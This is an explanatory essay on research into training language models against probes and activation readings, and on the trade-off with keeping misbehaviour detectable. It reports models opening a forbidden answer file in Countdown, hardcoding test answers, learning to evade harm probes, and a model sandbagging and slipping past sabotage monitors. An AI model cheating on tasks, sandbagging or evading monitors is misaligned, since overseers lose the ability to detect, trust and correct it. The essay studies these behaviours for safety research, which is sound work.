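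Suppose a classifier's "waterbird" score is 2 × bird + 3 × background, and one photograph has a background reading of 0.5. The slope along the background direction is 3, and squaring it gives a slope penalty of 9. Gradient × input is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a penalty of 2.25. If the readings are fixed, either penalty reaches zero across the photographs only if the weight of 3 drops to 0. The background reading can stay at 0.5, so the model still encodes the background but no longer uses it. Fel and colleagues prove that all their variants agree in this way for any linear score on fixed activations. In effect, they apply the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to an internal concept instead of pixels. The choice of variant does matter in real networks, which are not linear.

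### Birds, golf balls and chest drains

The last-layer penalties that worked well against the background shortcut on Waterbirds differed in how readable they left the background. With the slope penalty, the original background direction still had a detection score near 1.0 (0.5 is chance). With the most accurate penalties, the score fell towards chance, and a new nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background. The network had apparently stopped representing the background in that layer, rather than representing it but ignoring it.

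This hardly matters for a bird classifier, but a chatbot that no longer represented harm couldn't recognise a harmful request. Applying the penalty in the middle of the network avoided the problem. This somewhat lowered accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, to between 85.9% and 93.8%, but the original direction scored at least 0.98 with every penalty.

Fel and colleagues also trained classifiers to follow conditional rules, such as "rely on the tee if there is one, and otherwise on the ball" for photographs of golf balls. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the "golf ball" score by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. A classifier trained to rely only on the ball lost about 50% when the ball was covered and nothing when the tee was covered. The conditional rule is arbitrary and wouldn't improve recognition of golf balls, but covering parts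 of the picture directly tests what a classifier relies on, and the penalties had changed that as intended.

A more practical test used chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. A linear classifier on top of a frozen medical image model reached 33.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%. Reliance penalties closed most of this gap when the researchers computed the drain direction from 600 X-rays labelled for drains.

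They then tried to find the shortcut without drain labels. They took the 120 sparse autoencoder features that best separated the two diagnoses in the training data and had a language model rate how likely each was to be a false cue. One version of the instructions mentioned drains, and another asked only for cues that weren't evidence of the disease. Penalising reliance on the highest-rated features worked as well as or better than balanced training in several cases, perhaps because the features also included other false cues, such as electrode leads and image borders.

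Someone could therefore correct a shortcut without first knowing what it was. But 56% is poor for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Each combination also had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes the figure by 4 points. The researchers chose the penalty's settings using validation patients from all four combinations, so the method still needed some labelled counterexamples.

### Sycophancy with no visible source

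The unwanted cue is easy to identify in these image experiments, but Fel and colleagues also studied a behaviour whose cause nobody could find in the training data. The OLMo models, whose training data are public, become more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked factual multiple-choice questions, objected to the model's answers and counted how often it changed them.

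A language model judged fewer than 1% of the replies in the preference data to be sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. The trained model's sycophancy probably comes from the difference between the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred replies and is more than ten times as sycophantic as the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. A model trained to favour the larger model's replies over the smaller one's may pick up the trait from thousands of pairs that don't look sycophantic individually.

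This explains why some simpler remedies did badly. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated a sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly. Filtering, an inoculation prompt and a lower reward for replies that looked sycophantic all did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall.

The gradient × input penalty worked much better. Sycophancy in the 7-billion-weight model stayed close to its level before DPO, and the model kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six standard benchmarks. Results were similar for the models with 13 and 32 billion weights, though the largest had become less sycophantic to begin with, so its result is less certain. Among the alternatives, preventative steering with the same direction came closest to matching the penalty. Variants of the penalty based on noise or swapping failed, so the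 success depends on the gradient × input form.

Copying the weights of five neighbouring layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model reproduced about 75% of the reduction, and average benchmark accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. The penalty had therefore changed the computation that leads the model to give in, mostly in the layers just before the one it was applied to. Sycophancy also remained easy to detect. The original direction's detection score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly fitted probe detected it perfectly throughout training.

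### Rewards for correcting false claims

Expression penalties are more useful when a model learns from its own outputs, because a reader can score each one as the model produces it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, an earlier Goodfire study, used such scores as rewards to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B-IT. It is expensive to check every factual claim in a long answer, but a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true. The method uses four probes:

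- one finds the factual claims in an answer;
- one estimates whether each claim is false;
- one scores retractions, in which the model withdraws a claim;
- one scores corrections, in which the model replaces a claim with a true one.

When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim and write the accompanying text. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic. During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not directly change the activations they scored. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, provided the labels used to train the probes.

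The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Out of every 100 false claims in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer reduce false claims in the rest of it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims, on net | 13 |
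| Total | 58 |

Only the first row describes the trained model working alone. The other 48 points depend on running the probes while the model writes, and the full result also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction and keep the best one. Some of this benefit doesn't require the new training. The original model had about 31% fewer hallucinations when it was run with the same probes and its own corrections were placed in its answers. The corrections also made the model a little more cautious, reducing its factual claims per answer from 63.6 to 59.1.

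The 10-point gain seems to be a real change in behaviour. Without corrections in its answers, the trained model made almost exactly as many claims as the original (63.4), and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time in a blind comparison, so the model hadn't just learned to say less. Most benchmark scores barely moved, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results with much the same prompts, so the probes may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, which the grading would then miss. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

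With probes, the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 to compute, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had graded everything.

### A file the model must not open

Hallucination is hard to grade, but the next experiment had a simple reward that favoured the wrong behaviour. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model knew only a range that contained the target. A file held the exact target, and the instructions told the model not to open it. A correct answer on attempt n earned

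r = 0.8 + 0.2 / n

which is 1.0 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second, whether or not the model had opened the file. It could also earn full reward honestly by discovering that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

With this reward alone, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. The researchers then subtracted an internal reading from the reward,

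r′ = r − λ × s

where s is how strongly the activations in one attempt pointed along a direction for forbidden actions, measured in standard deviations from the average of 32 attempts at the same problem. With λ at 0.4, a first-time solution with s = 1 earns 0.6, and one with s = −1 earns 1.4. (The researchers reduced λ when the rewards in a group were nearly equal.)

This almost eliminated use of the file within about ten updates, and by the end of training the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. A random direction did not have this effect, so the improvement depended on what the direction represented and not just on having another term in the reward. The same control undermined the visual-grounding methods. Discarding every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. The comparison does not include a plain penalty for opening the file, although a program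 could detect when the model opened it without looking inside the model.

The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Countdown, ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Countdown, score from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
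| Countdown, score from a frozen reference model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

These are among the clearest signs that scoring internal readings can improve behaviour on an unfamiliar task. The habit of looking at the lowest number in a range is useless in chess, so the models must have learned something more general. But both tasks test the same kind of cheating, reading a file that contains the answer despite an instruction not to, so the result doesn't show whether the models would resist other kinds, such as editing the program that grades them.

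All versions of the internal score worked about equally well on behaviour in Countdown, but they affected the original probe differently. After 150 updates, its accuracy on held-out examples from before training had fallen from 98% to 57% when the gradient passed through the score, and to between 87% and 90% otherwise. A newly fitted probe was 97% to 98% accurate in every case.

### Frozen and updated probes

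In Countdown the internal score corrected a reward that also paid for solving the problem. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, made the probe the only source of guidance about harm. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. Each token of a model's answer added

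max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss, where z is the probe's score and a positive score indicates harm. A token with z = 2 costs 3, and a token with z at or below −1 costs nothing. The gradient passed through the probe into the activations. A further penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour on harmless requests.

Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used 16 nonlinear probes at once and penalised a token if any probe detected harm. Whether the probes stayed frozen mattered most. Training against frozen probes changed the readings without fixing the behaviour. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both models and every kind of probe.

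In the other runs, the researchers trained the probes further after each change to the model, using its current activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers. Harmful compliance then fell substantially, while scores on knowledge, maths and instruction following stayed close to the original. The 16 nonlinear probes worked better than the single probe, although both had detected harm about equally well before training.

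The new behaviour wasn't always what a developer would want. Plain refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' responses to harmful requests. The models often changed the subject, gave empty instructions or produced disrupted text, especially Mistral. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" dish is a delicious one and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The loss penalises answers that the probe scores as harmful, but doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

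The trained models also kept their low harmfulness scores when the researchers applied a standard method for removing refusals. Their scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the ordinary Llama model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. This is weaker evidence than the numbers suggest, because the trained models hardly ever refuse and so the method had few refusals to remove.

The results on honesty were better. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against probes for deception, then tested it on MASK, a different dataset that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise claims to believe. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several, without a loss of general ability. The answers stayed coherent and relevant, and the model didn't raise its score by avoiding the questions. For example, when asked to argue that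 *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented evidence, while the trained model challenged the premise.

### Reading a frozen copy instead

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same starting models and training data, comparing Libon and colleagues' method with a reward computed from a frozen copy of the original model. They gave the copy the text written by the model in training and measured how far the copy's activations lay along a harm direction. Both studies call their reader "frozen", but Libon and colleagues froze only the probe, so training could still alter the activations it read. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text, so training has to change the text to change the score.

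For each method, the table shows the least harmful model that kept at least 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of one set of safe requests. The "safe requests" column uses a separate set that was not used to choose the models. The last column shows the detection score of the original harm probe.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
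| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, updated probe | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, updated probe | 0.19 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen copy | 0.01 | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers and hardly affected the original probe. On a second set of harmful requests, also not used in the selection, the models scored at most 0.03 with the frozen copy and between 0.21 and 0.30 with the updated probe. With the frozen copy, Mistral left a third of the new safe requests unanswered, so Fel and colleagues understate the drawback for that model when they describe it as a few more refusals. A developer might reasonably prefer the less safe model for some uses. Most of these results come from one training run per setting.

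The two methods differ in several ways, so Fel and colleagues tested some of the differences separately. Direct gradients seem to cause the damage to the original probe. When the gradient passed through the probe, its detection score fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers kept updating the probe. The score stayed between 0.84 and 0.86 when they used the same probe's score only as a reward. Adding the direct gradient to a method that otherwise relied on the frozen copy lowered the detection score from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

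Freezing the copy mattered less for behaviour than the choice of reader. Fel and colleagues got about the same reduction in harm by rewarding the model according to its own activations, as long as they recomputed the harm direction after every update and kept the gradient out of the score. In one test, they began the model's answer with a few compliant words. Harmfulness was 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama after training with the difference-of-averages direction, but between 0.31 and 0.44 after training with probes on the same frozen copy. The difference of averages was also a better training signal than a probe on the bird task.

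This also helps explain why the studies seem to disagree about updating the probe. Updating was essential for Libon and colleagues, whose gradient passed through the probe, and Fel and colleagues confirmed this when they reran the method. Harmfulness stalled between 0.53 and 0.62 with a fixed probe and eventually fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 with an updated one, but by then the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe requests. A reward that acts only through the text doesn't need the same updates to work.

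A frozen copy doesn't guarantee good behaviour if training goes on for too long. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01 and the original probe still worked, but the models had become much less useful. They responded to harmful requests with long moralising speeches or strings of refusal phrases, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe requests and Llama only 58%.

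### What newly fitted probes found

Newly fitted linear probes could usually still find the concept, even when the original probe had failed. In the longest Mistral run with gradients through the probe, the original probe's detection score fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.87. New probes also worked after Libon and colleagues trained with updated probes, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 for harm (0.88 and 0.89 in the original models) and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 in the original models). Developers who train this way should therefore fit new probes afterwards.

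Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, and the examples in these tests limit what the results show. Fel and colleagues tested their harm probes on existing answers from a public dataset, their Countdown probes on attempts recorded before training, and their sycophancy probes on replies written from templates. Libon and colleagues tested new probes on the same kind of data they had used to fit them. A high score therefore shows that the trained model still represents the difference between good and bad text it receives. It doesn't establish that a probe would catch the trained model when it is about to misbehave, which happens less often and is harder to label.

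Goodfire develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in these methods, which makes evidence from other groups more important than usual. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had earlier used probes to make models less toxic. They too found that new probes recovered high accuracy after training, and that the original probe could remain useful when the model learned from preferences between its answers. But they couldn't tell whether their preference-trained models had stopped representing toxic content as they wrote or had only stopped producing it.

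Together with the results of Libon and colleagues, this independently supports Goodfire's claims that training on internal readings can change behaviour and that the target concept often remains detectable. It doesn't test Goodfire's reliance penalties, the transfer from Countdown to chess or the advantage of a frozen copy. Fel and colleagues have released their code, which should make their results easier to check. Those results don't show whether the concepts would remain as easy to detect in the largest current models, or after much longer training. Some researchers would rather not use detectors in training at all.

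## What are the safety side effects, and how should they be weighed against the gains?

Training on a model's internals can affect safety in ways that the method's own scores don't measure. It may change how the model handles requests unrelated to the target concept, which developers can discover with the right tests. It may also weaken the detectors developers use to find misbehaviour. This effect is harder to discover and is the main reason some researchers oppose these methods.

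### Steering against hallucination, testing for refusal

Preventative steering, which adds a trait's direction only during fine-tuning, became attractive partly because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues tested whether it also preserves a model's refusals in a November 2026 audit. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach either sycophancy or hallucination, while applying preventative steering against the same trait at 13 strengths from 0 to 3.

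The three safety benchmarks were HarmBench, StrongREJECT and a set of unsafe requests from XSTest. HarmBench and StrongREJECT both measure how far a model goes along with harmful requests. A purpose-built classifier labels the HarmBench responses, while GPT-4o-mini scored the StrongREJECT responses against a rubric. For XSTest, GPT-4 judged whether the model complied or refused. The table shows attack success on HarmBench (the share of harmful requests the model carried out) without steering and at the strongest setting, and how strongly the model still expressed the trait at that setting.

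| Model | Hallucination data: attack success | Hallucination left | Sycophancy data: attack success | Sycophancy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination cut attack success by 39 to 85 points. Within any one series of strengths, MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points and the answers stayed coherent, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the drop in attack success. Most of that drop came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the models still expressed hallucination at more than 96%. The steering therefore affected refusal much more than it affected hallucination.

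Attacks succeeded less often, but the improvement was uneven. Attack success fell close to zero for both Qwen models on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, yet the smaller model still complied with roughly 25% to 30% of the unsafe XSTest requests, and the larger with roughly 37% to 43%. On Llama, attack success fell to 14.5% and then rose again as the steering got stronger.

With sycophancy, the benchmarks gave conflicting results on every model. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench score didn't change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, which is an improvement, and compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who had run only one of these tests could have concluded that steering made the model safer, less safe or no different.

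The hallucination result also has a confound. Without steering, attacks on Llama succeeded 61% of the time after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data, and the Qwen models showed similar gaps. The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, and Tang and colleagues think that steering may mostly have counteracted this damage. They report no safety scores for the original models, so it is unclear how much of the damage steering undid. The steered Llama complied with 22% of the HarmBench requests, which would be an incomplete repair if the original model complied with 10%, but an improvement on the original if it complied with 40%.

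The audit did not test a random vector, so it can't show whether the effect depends specifically on the hallucination direction. The tests also covered only unsafe requests, and a model that refuses more of those may refuse more harmless ones too. Each figure comes from a single run, and for the 14-billion-weight model the researchers chose the steering layers by scaling up from the smaller Qwen. A fall of 39 points or more on all three models is unlikely to be chance, but Llama's 3.7-point rise with sycophancy steering could easily be. The audit is good evidence that steering can change refusal while capability scores stay steady, but much weaker evidence of the direction of that change in a new case.

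### The case for keeping detectors out of training

Developers can catch a change in refusal with better tests, but critics of training on internals worry more about losing the tests themselves. Byrnes (2026) quotes the best-known version of this argument, published by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in 2025, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's output, and not on what a technique finds about how the model produced it. If they train on those findings, he argues, the model learns to defeat the technique, and they lose sight of misbehaviour where they most need to see it. He calls training on the findings "the most forbidden technique".

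Byrnes also quotes a similar argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022. Yudkowsky argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are only harder to detect. This claim is more careful than the slogan because it allows that the training may partly work. The dispute is then over how much of each effect a given method produces.

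### Behaviour is a proxy too

Supporters of research on these methods answer that all training works this way. Developers cannot directly measure whether a model is aligned, so they train on something they can measure, such as a grader's opinion of the output, and a model can learn to fool the grader too. They add that some properties may be easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour, such as whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

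Critics reply that they hold internals to the same standard as anything else a developer might train on. A developer who has trained on behaviour can still check the reasoning text, and one who distrusts the reasoning text can still check the activations. After training on the activations, the developer has no deeper evidence to check. If the bad behaviour seems to be gone, the developer can't tell whether the model has changed or has only become harder to read.

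*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the experiments, disputes this ordering and argues that training on activations is safer than training on reasoning text. If training removes a computation from the text, no other text monitor can recover it, whereas developers can hold back from training some probes fitted on different data or at different layers. People also read reasoning text directly, so spoiling it removes a signal they already use. The review concedes that a probe-based penalty also changes the text. The evasions researchers have seen so far were easy for a reader to spot, such as a model presenting a cheat as sound engineering.

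I find the critics' point stronger in principle than in current practice, where "internals" covers many different tools.

### One set of tools for training, another for testing

In his essay for Goodfire, McGrath proposes using some tools for training and others for testing before release. Training needs tools that take little compute, because they run at every step, and sparse autoencoders would suit it. A pre-release test happens once, so it can use slower, more thorough tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model over a long period. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model. He also notes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that came to violate it could evade several of them at once.

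The July review's central condition for training on a proxy is that other measures, uncorrelated with it, remain available for validation. Two measures can be correlated because training on one degrades both, or because both miss the same misbehaviour from the start. Neither kind of correlation is easy to measure.

An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, described in the review, shows why the choice of held-out tool matters. Models trained by reinforcement learning to write Python functions had access to the test that would score them, and they began to hardcode the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The detection score of general deception probes, fitted on other kinds of data, fell from about 0.99 before training to between 0.38 and 0.66 after it, although no probe was part of the reward. The models had come to treat the cheat as legitimate, and the share of responses that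 endorsed it rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A new probe fitted on examples of this cheat still detected it perfectly.

This result poses a problem for both sides. Keeping a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working, since ordinary training can ruin it too, and adding a probe penalty didn't increase the drift. But the probe that still worked needed labelled examples of the cheat, which developers won't have for misbehaviour they don't yet know about. The general probes, which developers would want to hold back for an audit, failed.

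Gupta and Jenner ran a harsher experiment that rewarded models for harmful text that a probe failed to flag. About 30% of the evasion remained when they ran identical text through the original and trained models, so training had changed the activations themselves. The models had no honest way to earn the reward. According to the review, this may explain why the results differed from those of the hallucination study by Prasad and colleagues, in which a model could always state what it knew and admit what it didn't know.

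Some supporters also oppose refitting the probe throughout training, because this could make the concept undetectable to any probe of that kind. So far, the evidence is less worrying. New linear probes still worked after Libon and colleagues trained this way, though the models were small.

Another option is to train for readable reasoning without using a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a label-free reward for reasoning text that helps predict the model's own output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. As with the listener reward, this is better evidence that monitors can use the text than that the text is faithful.

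### Rewards that don't reshape what the detector reads

Byrnes agrees with the critics that straightforward training on the internals of today's language models is almost certainly a bad idea. He defends such training for a different design, based on the human brain. People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward seems to respond to the content of beliefs. But the distress doesn't directly rewrite the belief. In his simplified account, the reward changes what a person wants, while a separate learning process updates beliefs according to whether they predict the world. Training therefore can't directly make the belief unreadable.

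Byrnes later corrected himself. Suppose a model already has two ways to deceive someone, only one of which triggers the detector. The reward won't directly create the undetected plan, but if the model tries it by chance, the reward will make it more common. He still considers the design less obviously doomed, because the reward can't reshape beliefs at will. He doesn't claim it is robust even in people, who can learn to avoid whatever sets off an unpleasant social reaction while still fully understanding the situation.

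The correction also applies to Goodfire's frozen copy, which resembles this design, because a model can still learn to write text that the copy misjudges.

### Is there a working check to protect?

Supporters also question the value of the safety checks that critics want to protect. They argue that nobody yet has a trustworthy lie detector for language models, and that audits before release have used interpretability only experimentally. On this view, giving up a promising training method to protect an unproven check would be a mistake.

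This reply has become weaker as developers have begun to use such tools. OpenAI's monitoring system now starts with probes on activations, followed by models that review reasoning and actions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The reply is also a problem for the people who make it, because if no internal detector is trustworthy, nobody can use one to confirm that training on internals removed the misbehaviour instead of hiding it. Critics expect developers to adopt a useful method unless someone proves that it causes hiding, and they think the burden should be on proving that it doesn't.

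### A calculation with 1,000 models

The trade-off depends on two numbers, the share of models that are bad (b) and the share of bad models that the detector catches (d):

share of models that are bad and uncaught = b × (1 − d)

In an invented example, 10% of models are bad and the detector catches 80% of them. Training on the detector cuts the share of bad models to 4%, but the detector then catches only 40% of those.

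| Out of 1,000 models | Detector kept out of training | Detector used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 40 |
| Bad and caught | 80 | 16 |
| Bad and uncaught | 20 (2%) | 24 (2.4%) |

Training removed more than half of the bad models, but more bad models went undetected than without it. The number undetected would be the same with or without training if the detection rate after training, d, were 50%, because 4% × (1 − 0.5) = 2%.

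A lower detection rate after training does not prove that models have learned to hide. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 bad models, and training fixes 60 of those 80 and changes nothing else. The detector then catches 20 of the remaining 40, so the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50% even though no model has learned to hide. Training passes the break-even point only if it fixes more of the models that the detector would have missed than it makes undetectable among those the detector would have caught.

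The comparison also depends on what developers do with a caught model. If they discard it and train another until one passes, 2.2% of the models that pass are bad without training on the detector (20 in 920), and 2.4% are bad with it (24 in 984). In that case, the break-even detection rate drops slightly, to about 47%.

How much a held-out detector helps depends on whether training degrades it along with the first. Suppose it catches 80% of bad models and its misses are independent of the first detector's. If training doesn't affect it, 4 bad models per 1,000 get past both detectors without training on the first one, and 4.8 with it. The absolute difference is now small. But if the held-out detector also falls to 40%, then 40 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4 bad models get through, more than three times as many as without the training.

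Nobody has measured any of these quantities for frontier models. There is no agreed count of how many frontier models are bad, and detection rates come from models in which researchers planted a fault. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that those rates depend heavily on how the model acquired the fault. Experiments on training against probes measure how often a model gives bad answers and how well a probe ranks good and bad text. Neither figure can be converted into the share of bad models caught.

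### What OpenAI reports and recommends

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, covers the same two quantities. It reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

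In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Flags count only detected misbehaviour. If a monitor caught 80 of every 100 bad actions by one model and 40 of every 100 by another, the second would receive half as many flags even if both misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests that told the model to evade, so a lower detection rate probably isn't the main explanation for the drop, but the flag counts alone aren't enough to rule it out.

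Models can become harder to monitor even when developers don't use a detector in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured monitorability indirectly, through how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. Its earlier *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* was more optimistic, finding that reinforcement learning at the scales then current didn't seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and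 is easier to monitor, but costs more to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

When Astra appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by its looped architecture, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, called for an industry standard on monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

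OpenAI's stated rule for reinforcement learning is close to Mowshowitz's, at least for reasoning text. Its September 2026 guidelines advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines are recommendations, not evidence that every training run has followed them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. It has also released data and code that let other developers run many of the same tests.

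At the end of November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before safeguards catch up. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would give developers a reason to weigh any loss of monitorability against a method's gains, since a method that made a model harder to monitor could delay the next model.

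### What to measure before adopting a method

A developer considering one of these methods should test the original model (which the steering audit left out), a model trained the same way without the method, and one trained with a random direction in place of the chosen one. Each version needs several runs and several safety benchmarks, plus harmless requests to check for excessive refusal.

Developers have to measure the rate of bad behaviour independently of the detector. A forbidden file like the one in Countdown works well for this. Developers can use a monitor's flags only if they also know what share of bad actions the monitor catches in each model.

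The calculation also needs that share, which the developer should measure on the trained model's own misbehaviour rather than on old examples. The held-out tools should include at least one that needs no examples of the particular fault. The developer should choose them before training begins and use small experiments to check whether they degrade when training uses the others. Later training can undo readability, as it did with RECAP, so the developer should test the final model again.

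Sample size will be a serious obstacle. With 100 independently trained bad models, an observed detection rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, barely enough to distinguish it from the break-even rate of 50%. Few developers could afford to train 100 full-scale models for this purpose. They could run the comparison on many small models, but small models may not behave like large ones. They could also count bad actions within a few large models, but a thousand actions by one model show only how well a detector works on that model's way of misbehaving, and other models may misbehave differently.
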